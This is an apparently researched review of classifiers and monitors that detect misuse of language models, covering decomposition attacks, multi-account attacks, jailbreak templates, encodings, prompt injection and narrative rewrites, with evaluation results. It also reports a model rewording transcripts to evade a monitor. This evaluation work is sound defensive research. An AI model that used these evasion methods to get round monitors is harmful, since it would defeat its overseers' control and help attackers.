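A defence can overcome the limit of judging each request alone by using more information, most obviously the same user's earlier requests. Brown and colleagues call defences that use these earlier requests "stateful" and compare them with ordinary guards.

The first test measured how well a guard, judging one request at a time, could distinguish parts of the refused biology questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data. For jailbreak prompts, the AUC was 0.71 before training and 0.89 after, so split questions were harder to detect both times.

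These AUCs could be too low or too high. Each part inherits its label from the question it came from, so an ordinary biology question counts as harmful if it was part of a refused one, which makes the guard look worse. But GPT-4.1 had rewritten all of the refused questions and none of the WMDP questions, so a guard trained on both might have learned to recognise the rewriting, much as the simple classifier recognised the leftover passage in Sun and colleagues' data.

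The stateful version keeps up to 30 of the requests from each user that the trained guard scores as most suspicious, and a second classifier reads them together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 when the second classifier was Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model probably gained more because it was better at working out how the requests fitted together. Keeping the most suspicious requests also works better than keeping the latest ones, because a long run of ordinary requests would push earlier evidence out of a fixed window.

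False alarms remained a serious problem. At 90% recall, only 13% to 19% of the stateful defence's flags were correct, depending on how many ordinary requests the attackers mixed in. The paper's table lists the remaining 81% to 87% as the false-positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong. The table does not give the share of harmless users who were flagged, which could be much lower.

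The simulated harmless users were also unusually hard to recognise as such, because their requests apparently came from WMDP questions about hazardous biology. Most customers of a real service ask about other things, so a defence like this might raise fewer false alarms there. The provider would also need to link requests from the same person, which Brown and colleagues assume it can do through a stable account.

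## Monitors that read the whole conversation

If an attacker sends all the parts of a split task in one conversation, a classifier that reads the whole conversation, usually called a monitor, can put them together. Most of the monitors researchers have tested are ordinary language models prompted to give a suspicion score. On split tasks, these monitors recover most of the lost recall, but their false-positive rate is too high for a large service. The parts in these tests also seem easier to recognise than those in DecompBench.

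### From AgentHarm to full transcripts

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 handwritten, explicitly malicious tasks for AI agents. One task is to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport.

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen and colleagues adapted AgentHarm's tasks to build a dataset, DecomposedHarm. They split each harmful goal into a series of seemingly harmless requests, had people check the splits, and marked the request at which the goal becomes achievable. Their sequential monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent after each one, and stops the conversation when the estimate passes a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report that a small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in its prompt did better than reasoning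 models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of the conversation. It also gives full credit for a flag on the first request, when the user may have asked only for a web search.

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at Oxford published a benchmark of about 6,200 full transcripts, including the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results. They started from 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests in DecomposedHarm, and the language model Gemma 4 26B wrote everything else. The harmful series have a median of seven requests, and each harmful series also appears in a harder version with harmless requests mixed in.

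Another 2,828 transcripts concern prompt injection, in which a tool result such as an email contains a planted instruction that the agent may obey as though it came from the user. The agent ignores the instruction in 947 of these, which serve as the harmless controls. The remaining 1,644 transcripts are "refusal twins", copies of harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing.

### The harm window

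Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor flags an attack at the right time, so they labelled three points in each harmful transcript. $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action. $O$ is the first in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call from that point on. The harm window is

$$W = [E,\ O_{\text{exec}}],$$

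and a monitor earns credit under their interval metric only if its first flag falls inside $W$.

One of their transcripts, a credential-phishing attack with 72 messages numbered from 0, shows how this works.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email to trick employees into sending their passwords | Early, no credit |
| 25 | Commits to sending it ($E$) | Credit |
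| 32 | Sends it | Credit |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies and saves the passwords | Credit |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | Credit |
| 67 | Commits to sending the company's financial data to the attacker ($O$) | Credit |
| 68 | Sends the data ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | Credit |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late, no credit |

The metric is a poor measure of how much harm a flag prevents. It gives full credit to a monitor that first flags the conversation at message 67, when the attacker has had the passwords for more than 20 messages, and no credit to one that flags it at message 14, when blocking the conversation would have prevented the whole attack.

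Pramod and colleagues excluded early flags because a monitor that interrupts an agent too soon would disrupt legitimate work. That is true of a flag on message 1, but most early flags had a better basis. Of 21 they examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or a forged document. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake.

Nobody has published such labels for ExploitBench, so we cannot tell whether an average of 27 turns before the first flag was early or late.

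### How much recall comes back

The benchmark's 17 monitor configurations are 14 prompted language models and three guard-model set-ups. They differ mainly in how much they read and what they judge. A content-framed monitor rates the intent of the requests and other material in the conversation, while an action-framed one rates what the agent is doing now.

The table shows four monitors, all run on Gemma. AUC again measures how well a monitor ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing. Recall and the share of first flags inside the window are the best values each monitor reached while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

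| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message only, action-framed | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Whole conversation, content-framed | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.52 | None | None |
| Whole conversation, action-framed | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Quotes picked from the conversation, action-framed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

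Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed split attacks from about 22% to about 5%. It also worked better than reading single messages on all nine models that ran both kinds of monitor.

On split tasks, even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags were early, however. With thresholds fixed in advance, none of the main monitors raised its first flag late on more than 3% of attacks. Ordinary recall is therefore the more useful measure of how many attackers a monitor would stop.

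The content-framed monitor fails on injection because every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it. The monitor therefore rates the same suspicious text in harmful and harmless transcripts. Its false positive rate never fell below 63%, so the table gives no recall for it.

The refusal twins create a similar problem. When the agent refused at $E$, the content-framed monitor still flagged 95% of the conversations, compared with 47% for the action-framed monitor that read everything. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never carried out the harmful request. But the user still made the request, and a provider looking for attackers might well want to know that. Content-framed monitors are therefore better suited to finding malicious users than these two results suggest.

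Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points in this benchmark, but the dilution was mild. Pramod and colleagues gave each gap between harmful requests a 50% chance of being filled, so the transcripts grew from about 30 messages to 42 on average.

Much longer conversations could be harder to monitor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on a different detection task, with transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short transcripts did not predict the drop.

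Reading the whole conversation also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads it after each of $N$ equally long messages processes $N(N+1)/2$ messages' worth of text, which is about 15 times the conversation's length when $N$ is 30 and 150 times when $N$ is 300. Some systems can store and reuse part of that computation.

### What a 10% budget means

The recall figures above are for a monitor that flags one harmless conversation in ten. For a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that means 100,000 false alarms, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Blocking flagged conversations automatically would avoid the review but interrupt a tenth of harmless conversations. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for weapons-related misuse flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 conversations in a million.

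Pramod and colleagues chose 10% as a common limit that most of their monitors could meet. They also tried 2%, a limit from research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents. At 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma had no usable threshold. The monitors gave too many harmless conversations scores at or near the maximum, and no threshold can separate those from attacks with the same score.

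Claude Haiku 4.5's results give some idea of how much a stricter limit on false alarms would reduce recall. The model scored conversations in whole numbers from 1 to 10. With a threshold of 9, it flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, which was over the limit. With a threshold of 10, it flagged none, but its recall on split tasks was only 0.55. Because the model was tested on fewer than 150 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate at that threshold could still be about 2%.

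Even the full set of 525 harmless conversations used to score split tasks is too small to test a classifier against the false-alarm limits developers use. One false alarm in 525 is a rate of 0.19%, already above the 0.1% refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues mostly set their thresholds.

The recall figures also exclude 105 of the 1,164 harmful split transcripts. Pramod and colleagues dropped them because Claude Opus 5, which supplied the labels for $E$, found no concretely harmful action in them. That is reasonable if the simulated agent never did anything harmful, but some may be attacks whose harm was well hidden. If all 105 were real attacks and the monitor missed every one, a recall of 0.96 would fall to 0.87.

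### Inherited seeds

The Oxford transcripts avoid one fault of capability benchmarks, because the user doesn't state the goal at the start. But they are derived from AgentHarm, whose tasks are malicious by design, and splitting such a task can leave clues to the goal. In the phishing example, the user's last request includes an email address that begins with "financehacker".

A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of these attacks. The guard models that checked DecompBench's parts one at a time labelled about 97% of them harmless. The two tests differ in their thresholds and in what the monitors read, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the Oxford parts are easier to recognise. Kothamasu and colleagues warn that splitting tasks from benchmarks not designed for it may leave parts that still expose the harmful intent, which is partly why they built DecompBench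 from scratch.

The later datasets also rely more on machine-written material. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried generating tasks with language models and found the tasks unrealistic. They also used fixed code for their simulated tools so that a model wouldn't have to generate each tool's behavior. In the Oxford benchmark, Gemma generated both the agent's replies and the tool results.

Pramod and colleagues showed Gemma the attacker's goal so that it would interpret ambiguous requests correctly. As a result, the simulated agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user asked it to. One of the 25 tools on its list was even called "create_virus". An agent that was not shown the goal would probably leave fewer clues in its actions.

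Pramod and colleagues tested for this leak by regenerating 50 harmful transcripts without showing Gemma the goal. The content-framed monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, but 34 of the 40 first flags were on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions. The test therefore provides little evidence about the action-framed monitors, which judge the text that the leak would have changed.

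Attack benchmarks can also become circular in the strict sense, if a monitor's developers used the same attacks. Nine of the 14 prompted monitors use prompts that Chen and colleagues had already tried on DecomposedHarm, and the Oxford benchmark scores these monitors on requests from DecomposedHarm. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge the overlap when they confirm Chen and colleagues' finding that reading the whole conversation helps. They say their result reproduces only the direction of the effect.

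The overlap doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. On Gemma, the four prompts from that group with worked examples could not get below the 10% limit. The monitor that picks out quotes, which came from unrelated work, did about as well as the best of the nine.

Gemma also wrote the transcripts for which it was the main monitor. When Pramod and colleagues ran the content-framed monitor on ten models, the AUC on split tasks stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, so Gemma recognising its own style can't explain the result. However, all ten models read transcripts written by Gemma, so any clue in its writing would have been available to all of them.

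The risk of circularity will grow as developers train on these datasets. Removing duplicate transcripts would not be enough, because each harmful goal appears in an ordinary version, a harder version and usually three refusal twins. Several goals may also come from one original task. Only 77 of AgentHarm's 110 tasks are public, so if all 582 harmful series come from those, each task has an average of seven or eight.

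A developer should therefore keep everything derived from one original task on the same side of the split between training and test data. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this by keeping all the fragments of each harmful goal together. It also used the same models to break harmful and harmless goals into fragments, so that a classifier couldn't tell the two apart by writing style.

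Inherited seeds are only one reason for caution. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overestimate safety and that a good score is not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary. In their own small test, a model tried to hide attacks from a monitor by rewording stored transcripts, but it could not change what the agent had done. It succeeded on at most five of 40. They contrast this with *SLEIGHT-Bench* (2026), where the attacks were designed from the start to evade monitors, and a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor never caught 20 of the 40.

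### Attackers with several accounts

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still miss most of an attack if the attacker spreads it over several accounts. In the hacking exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught essentially all the attacks that split a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts. The spread-out attacks were still useful to the attacker, because a weaker model that solved none of the exercises alone solved 37% to 40% of them by directing a stronger model that never saw the whole task.

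*Magnet* (2026) compared attacks delivered in one message, over one conversation and across separate sessions. Splitting the attacks made them more successful against some models but made little difference against others.

Brown and Bhargav's team also built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and examines the suspicious groups. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The best monitor of single conversations caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81% to 87%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 20%, because they come from a separate test and count an attack as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its requests. The grouping monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and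 real services have far more harmless traffic than the test did.

TwinGate ignores accounts and compares each request with all earlier traffic. It caught more than 76% of harmful goals it had not seen in training, at a false-positive rate below 0.2%. However, its harmless requests came from general-purpose instruction datasets, so it may have learned to recognise the topics of the attacks.

A harder test includes requests from honest users who want the same things as the attacker. Sun and colleagues used such requests in their work on unlinkable accounts, which has the same lead author as TwinGate. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences they tried either broke these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and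 all succeeded within two.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs another source of information or control, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. Even perfect identity checks would not reveal the parts of an attack carried out with another company's model. The red-teamers who built exploits with Claude Fable 5.1 left the final assembly to a second model, so a monitor that read all their conversations with Fable 5.1 would have missed that step.

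## Classifiers on inputs unlike their training data

The monitors that did well on the Oxford transcripts were tested on attacks derived from AgentHarm, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would detect attacks from other sources. Researchers have studied this problem more directly in classifiers that take only a user's prompt as input, by changing the form of the test and measuring the effect on recall.

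A classifier can lose recall when a request comes in an unfamiliar form, such as a role-play or a very long document, when it concerns a subject missing from the training data, or when someone has worded it to avoid detection. More varied training data should help with new forms and subjects, but an attacker can respond to the retrained classifier by changing the wording again.

### Harmful questions with and without a jailbreak

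In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduce BELLS, a benchmark that varies how harmful a question is separately from how it is presented. It has 990 plain questions, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. They turned these into more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Most are templates that wrap the question in a story or a role-play. Others disguise the text itself, for instance by reversing it or converting it to Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

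They tested five products: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's LLM Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. For comparison, they told six general language models to output 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. They also ran Llama Guard 4 on the plain harmful questions.

The table shows the percentage of questions each system flagged. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's summary seems to swap the headings of its two overall detection rates, so the table follows the paper's results by category instead.

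| System | Plain harmful, all | Malware and hacking | CBRN | Expert advice | Harmful, in a jailbreak | Plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 96.7 | 100 | 30.0 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 89.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 30.0 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
| NeMo | 86.2 | 93.3 | 100 | 26.7 | 79.5 | 18.9 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 77.8 | 10.1 |
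| Llama Guard 4 | About 63 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 46.7 | Not tested | Not reported |
| LangKit | 23.6 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 0 | 54.9 | 6.3 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 0.6 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79.9 | 0.0 |

LLM Guard caught about 80% of harmful questions when they were inside a jailbreak, but almost none when they were asked directly. Prompt Guard showed the same pattern. A companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that such systems flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

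If a test's harmful cases are all jailbreaks and its harmless cases are all plain questions, it can't show whether a detector responds to harm or to the jailbreak template. On such a test, a detector that flags 80% of jailbreak templates, whatever the question inside, and never flags a plain question would have 80% recall and no false positives. LLM Guard's results on those two groups were almost exactly that, and its recall was higher than Mistral Large's. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester also needs plain harmful questions and harmless questions in templates.

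The problem is only partly visible even in the overall BELLS score. Each of the two detection rates counts for a quarter of the score, and avoiding false positives on plain questions counts for half. A system that flagged nothing would therefore score 0.50 out of 1, and LLM Guard scores 0.70. Mariaccia and colleagues left harmless questions in jailbreaks out of the score because they thought it was unclear how a system should treat them.

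The average over jailbreaks also hides failures on particular kinds of jailbreak. According to the companion post, LLM Guard's detection rate fell to 0% on simple encodings such as Base64. With the paper's weights, a system that missed every disguised text and caught all the other jailbreaks would still score 80.8%.

The makers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard designed them to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, so missing plain harmful questions is not really a failure to generalise. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a misuse filter has to deal with whatever users send. That is a good reason not to rely on either product alone, but it doesn't show that they are bad at detecting jailbreaks and injected instructions.

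The general models also didn't lead in every category. On expert advice, Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 flagged more questions than any general model. According to the companion post, the general models' results may reflect their developers' policies as well as their ability to recognise harm, which seems a likely explanation here. GPT-4 also supplied the initial labels for the dataset, so its first place is slightly circular. However, human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline questions, and the other five general models also scored higher overall than every specialised product, so the broader comparison doesn't depend on GPT-4.

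### What changed by 2026

The specialised classifiers have since caught up on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems on a successor to BELLS. The best specialised classifier on plain requests, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

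This doesn't show how Qwen3Guard handles jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues ran most specialised systems only on their intended task, so they didn't test the classifiers that did best on plain requests against jailbreaks. They ran Lakera Guard and many of the general models on both tasks. The table gives the percentage that some of these flagged in each of the four groups.

| System | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Harmful, in a jailbreak | Harmless, in a jailbreak |
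|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 89.6 | 20.3 | 95.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 | 0.3 | 90.5 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 0.3 | 88.2 | 14.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9 | 1.7 | 74.4 | 29.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4 | 0.1 | 68.2 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 14.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 perform similarly on plain requests. When the requests are inside jailbreaks, Mistral Large 3 misses about a third of the harmful ones and GPT-5.2 misses about a tenth. Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 have similar recall on both plain and jailbroken requests, but they classify harmless requests quite differently.

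The two halves of the table do not use exactly the same requests, because the jailbreak figures average over several datasets, some from other researchers. Still, the gap between Lakera Guard's last two figures is small enough to suggest that it responds mostly to the jailbreak. All five dedicated jailbreak detectors, including Lakera Guard, flagged over a quarter of harmless requests placed inside jailbreaks. Their median rate was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models.

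Flagging these harmless requests may matter little in a real service, since few people ask for recipes through a jailbreak template. A provider might even want to know who is trying out templates. The rate is mainly useful for diagnosing whether a detector relies on the template. A detector that does will probably miss the same harmful request in a form it doesn't recognise.

Newer or larger models were not reliably better at catching jailbreaks, but they usually raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% of harmful jailbreaks, compared with 76.6% for its predecessor, and flagged 14.4% of harmless ones, compared with 25.6%.

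### Gemini's probes on longer and stranger inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind researchers trained activation probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training data was short. It included 1,928 short attack prompts but only 41 attacks spread over several turns, and no jailbreaks. Except in one comparison, the researchers also left out very long inputs because training on them takes a lot of compute.

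The researchers then tested the probes on all of these. Each long attack was a prompt of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), with a harmful request placed before, after or within code from several software repositories. They set each probe's threshold by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed.

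| Attacks | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Very long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

The averaging probe fails on long inputs because it scores each token and takes the mean, so many harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful request. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +6 each, harmless tokens score −2 each, and the probe flags any mean above zero. The probe catches the request among 100 harmless tokens, where the mean is +2, but misses it among 899,900, where the mean is about −2. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop the dilution.

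The researchers tried to fix this with a design called MultiMax, which uses the highest score anywhere in the prompt. It missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones, because a million-token prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score.

The selected probe is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of those averages:

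$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. (The full probe has ten such sets of scores and weights.) One odd token now has less influence, and harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, without any long examples in its training data.

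The probe generalised well here, though the 3.0% may be slightly optimistic because the researchers developed these designs to solve the problem with long inputs and compared them on the same test sets. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the probe would handle a change its designers hadn't anticipated.

Training on long inputs also reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks, from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, found another design that generalised from short inputs to long ones. That design missed 4.8% of the long attacks.

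A conventional test might have led Google to choose the wrong probe. The researchers also compared the designs on public datasets about topics such as ethics and news, where the training and test examples came from the same source. The attention probe was among the best on these datasets, slightly ahead of the design Google selected. These results came from a different model and different tasks, but nothing in them indicated that the attention probe would miss almost nine in ten long attacks.

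The selected probe also seemed to do well on known jailbreaks. It had never been trained on a jailbreak, yet it missed fewer attacks when they were in jailbreaks than when the same attacks were asked plainly. But the test included no harmless requests in jailbreaks, so we can't tell whether the probe detected the harmful request inside the template or flagged the template itself, as the BELLS jailbreak detectors seem to do.

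Multi-turn conversations remained difficult to classify. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of these attacks as the selected probe, but it flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations about security, versus the probe's 11.5%. Another probe missed 5.4% of the attacks but flagged three quarters of those harmless conversations. General models had trouble with long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

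Google used these findings when it added probes to its public Gemini products, but the researchers say their techniques did not substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Whole datasets withheld from training

The Gemini researchers made planned changes to the form of the input. Fomin's test withholds each dataset from training in turn, so the test inputs can differ from the training data in many ways at once. AUC fell by about eight points on average for probes on a Llama model, but the drop varied a lot between datasets and models.

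For six of the datasets, Fomin compared a probe's accuracy on new examples from a dataset it had trained on with its accuracy when that dataset was left out of training. The largest drop was from 94.5% to 69.1%, and the smallest was from 97.9% to 96.7%. Where the drop is small, the remaining training data may include similar examples.

A probe that generalises well on one model may not do so on another. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, without training on any of them, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Across the four models that Fomin compared, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This variation is a reason for caution about the tests of Fable 5's safeguards that used Opus 4.8, with its own probe, as a substitute.

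Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight and removing the directions in the activations that identify a dataset. The remedies changed average performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing those directions made the probes worse, probably because they also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious.

Guard models appear in Fomin's study only as a comparison. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, and it flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. These figures are not withheld-dataset results, because Fomin did not train Llama Guard and could not remove anything from its training data. A proper test would require retraining the guard model once for every dataset, with that dataset withheld. Such retraining takes minutes for a simple probe but could be prohibitively expensive for a language model.

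### Which cause each test isolates

To isolate one cause, a test has to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Few of these tests do so completely.

| Test | What changes | Cause of any drop |
|---|---|---|
| BELLS, the same questions plain and in jailbreaks | The wrapping | Surface form |
| Gemini, known jailbreaks | The wrapping | Surface form |
| Gemini, very long inputs | The length, and which cyber requests appear | Mostly surface form |
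| BELLS-O, results by harm category | The subject | Subject, roughly |
| Fomin, withheld datasets | Form, subject and source together | Not separable |
| Gemini, attacks over several turns | The form, with the aim revealed gradually | Form and avoidance |
| Gemini, attacks rewritten as narratives | The wording, to hide the attack | Avoidance, in a weak form |

Jailbreak templates are borderline cases because they were written to get past some safeguard, but a fixed list of them is not adapted to the classifier under test. A drop in performance on such a list therefore shows how the classifier handles an unfamiliar form, and gives little idea of what an attacker could achieve by experimenting.

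The cleanest evidence about the effect of surface form came by accident from BELLS-O, for which Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests. Ministral 3B, a small model from the same company, caught about 97% of all the harmful requests. After another model reworded the 380 machine-written ones, Ministral's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A three-point drop over 1,100 requests is about 33 requests, or roughly 9% of those reworded. Ministral had apparently been detecting some requests by the Mistral model's writing style. The same thing could happen whenever models from one family both write a developer's test and judge it.

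Some input formats evade most detection systems. BELLS-O includes requests written in ASCII art, which uses characters to draw large letters. The median system caught 11.6% of the harmful ones, and the two systems that caught most of them also flagged most harmless ASCII art. An attacker would still need a model that can read the message, so ASCII art may not be as good a way to get help as plain text.

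There is less evidence about new subjects. BELLS-O's categories draw on roughly similar mixtures of sources, so differences in recall between them should come mainly from the subject. In a single run, Microsoft's content-safety service caught 93% of requests for sexual content and 90% of those about self-harm, but only 7% of cyber requests, probably because Microsoft did not design it to detect cyber misuse. Recall on one subject can therefore be useless for predicting recall on another. The results don't show how much recall a classifier loses when a subject is absent from its training data, because Waibl and colleagues didn't control what any system trained on.

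The narrative test comes closest to a deliberate attempt to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a natural part of a story, and the researchers checked that the target model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% on the original attacks to 42.5% on the rewritten ones. The researchers had first built an attacker that revised its prompts after learning whether they had worked, but it did not do significantly better than a single rewrite.

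## Test sets drawn from real use

Researchers write or generate most of the attacks in classifier tests, so the scores depend partly on how well those researchers imagine real misuse. One remedy is to score classifiers on real users' conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic both do to some extent. Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so a developer has to choose which ones to label, and the way it chooses them can raise or lower the score.

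### Hard conversations from production

By July 2025, OpenAI's standard set of prompts for disallowed content had become too easy. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a perfect score for the agent in six of eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. The score is the share of replies that a grading model judged not unsafe. OpenAI therefore added Production Benchmarks, a harder set of conversations representative of production data, most with several rounds of prompt and reply. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used both sets a month later.

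OpenAI found that its agent and its older model o3 scored the same on the standard prompts, but the agent scored higher in all 11 categories of the newer Production Benchmarks. The agent's scores ranged from 0.803 for threatening harassment to 0.989 for extremism. No category was specifically about hacking.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent average traffic.

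Picking cases this way also biases comparisons in favor of new models. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated, the first model would score 0% on a test made only of its own failures, while the second would score about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%, but attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. As a partial check, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

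All these scores measure the model's own replies. For Astra, OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks and the jailbreak prompts with its monitors off, so the results can't show how much misuse the monitors would catch.

### What OpenAI's monitors caught

OpenAI separately tests its two monitors, a fast topic classifier and a reasoning model that reviews what the classifier escalates. The biology figures in the table come from the ChatGPT agent card, and the cyber figures come from the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

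| Monitor | Test material | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, topic classifier | Resembles production traffic | 96.0 | 73.7 |
| Biology, reasoning monitor | Chosen to be hard | 83.8 | 64.7 |
| Cyber, topic classifier | Resembles production traffic | Over 90 | Not given |
| Cyber, reasoning monitor on user prompts | Chosen to be hard | 77.8 | 37.1 |
| Cyber, reasoning monitor on replies | Chosen to be hard | 88.8 | 24.1 |

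OpenAI largely chose the topic classifiers' recall by setting the thresholds to catch at least 95% of biology content and 90% of cyber content, so the number of false alarms at those thresholds is more informative. The recall figures also measure how well the classifiers detect a topic, not misuse. A disguised attack may look less like cybersecurity than an ordinary question about passwords does.

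OpenAI tested its reasoning monitors on a much harder set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Experts labeled every example. The monitors may well do better on ordinary misuse than on this set, but they could do worse on misuse that nobody at OpenAI has found, because a missed jailbreak can be added to the test only after someone notices it.

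The two biology figures come from tests on different material, so their product, about 80%, isn't the whole system's recall for dangerous content in either test.

OpenAI reprinted the earlier figures for GPT-5 instead of retesting the monitors, but it did check the monitors against some successful attacks on the model. Red-teamers on Gray Swan's platform submitted 277 good jailbreaks on biological weapons, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. It reviewed ten from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It attributed the other two to errors in its grading.

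This is the more useful kind of recall, limited to attacks that had already got past the model's own refusals. But the 60 examples cover only six kinds of jailbreak. The monitor apparently wasn't blocking these attacks at the time, so the red-teamers had little chance to adapt to it.

### The tests for GPT-6 Astra

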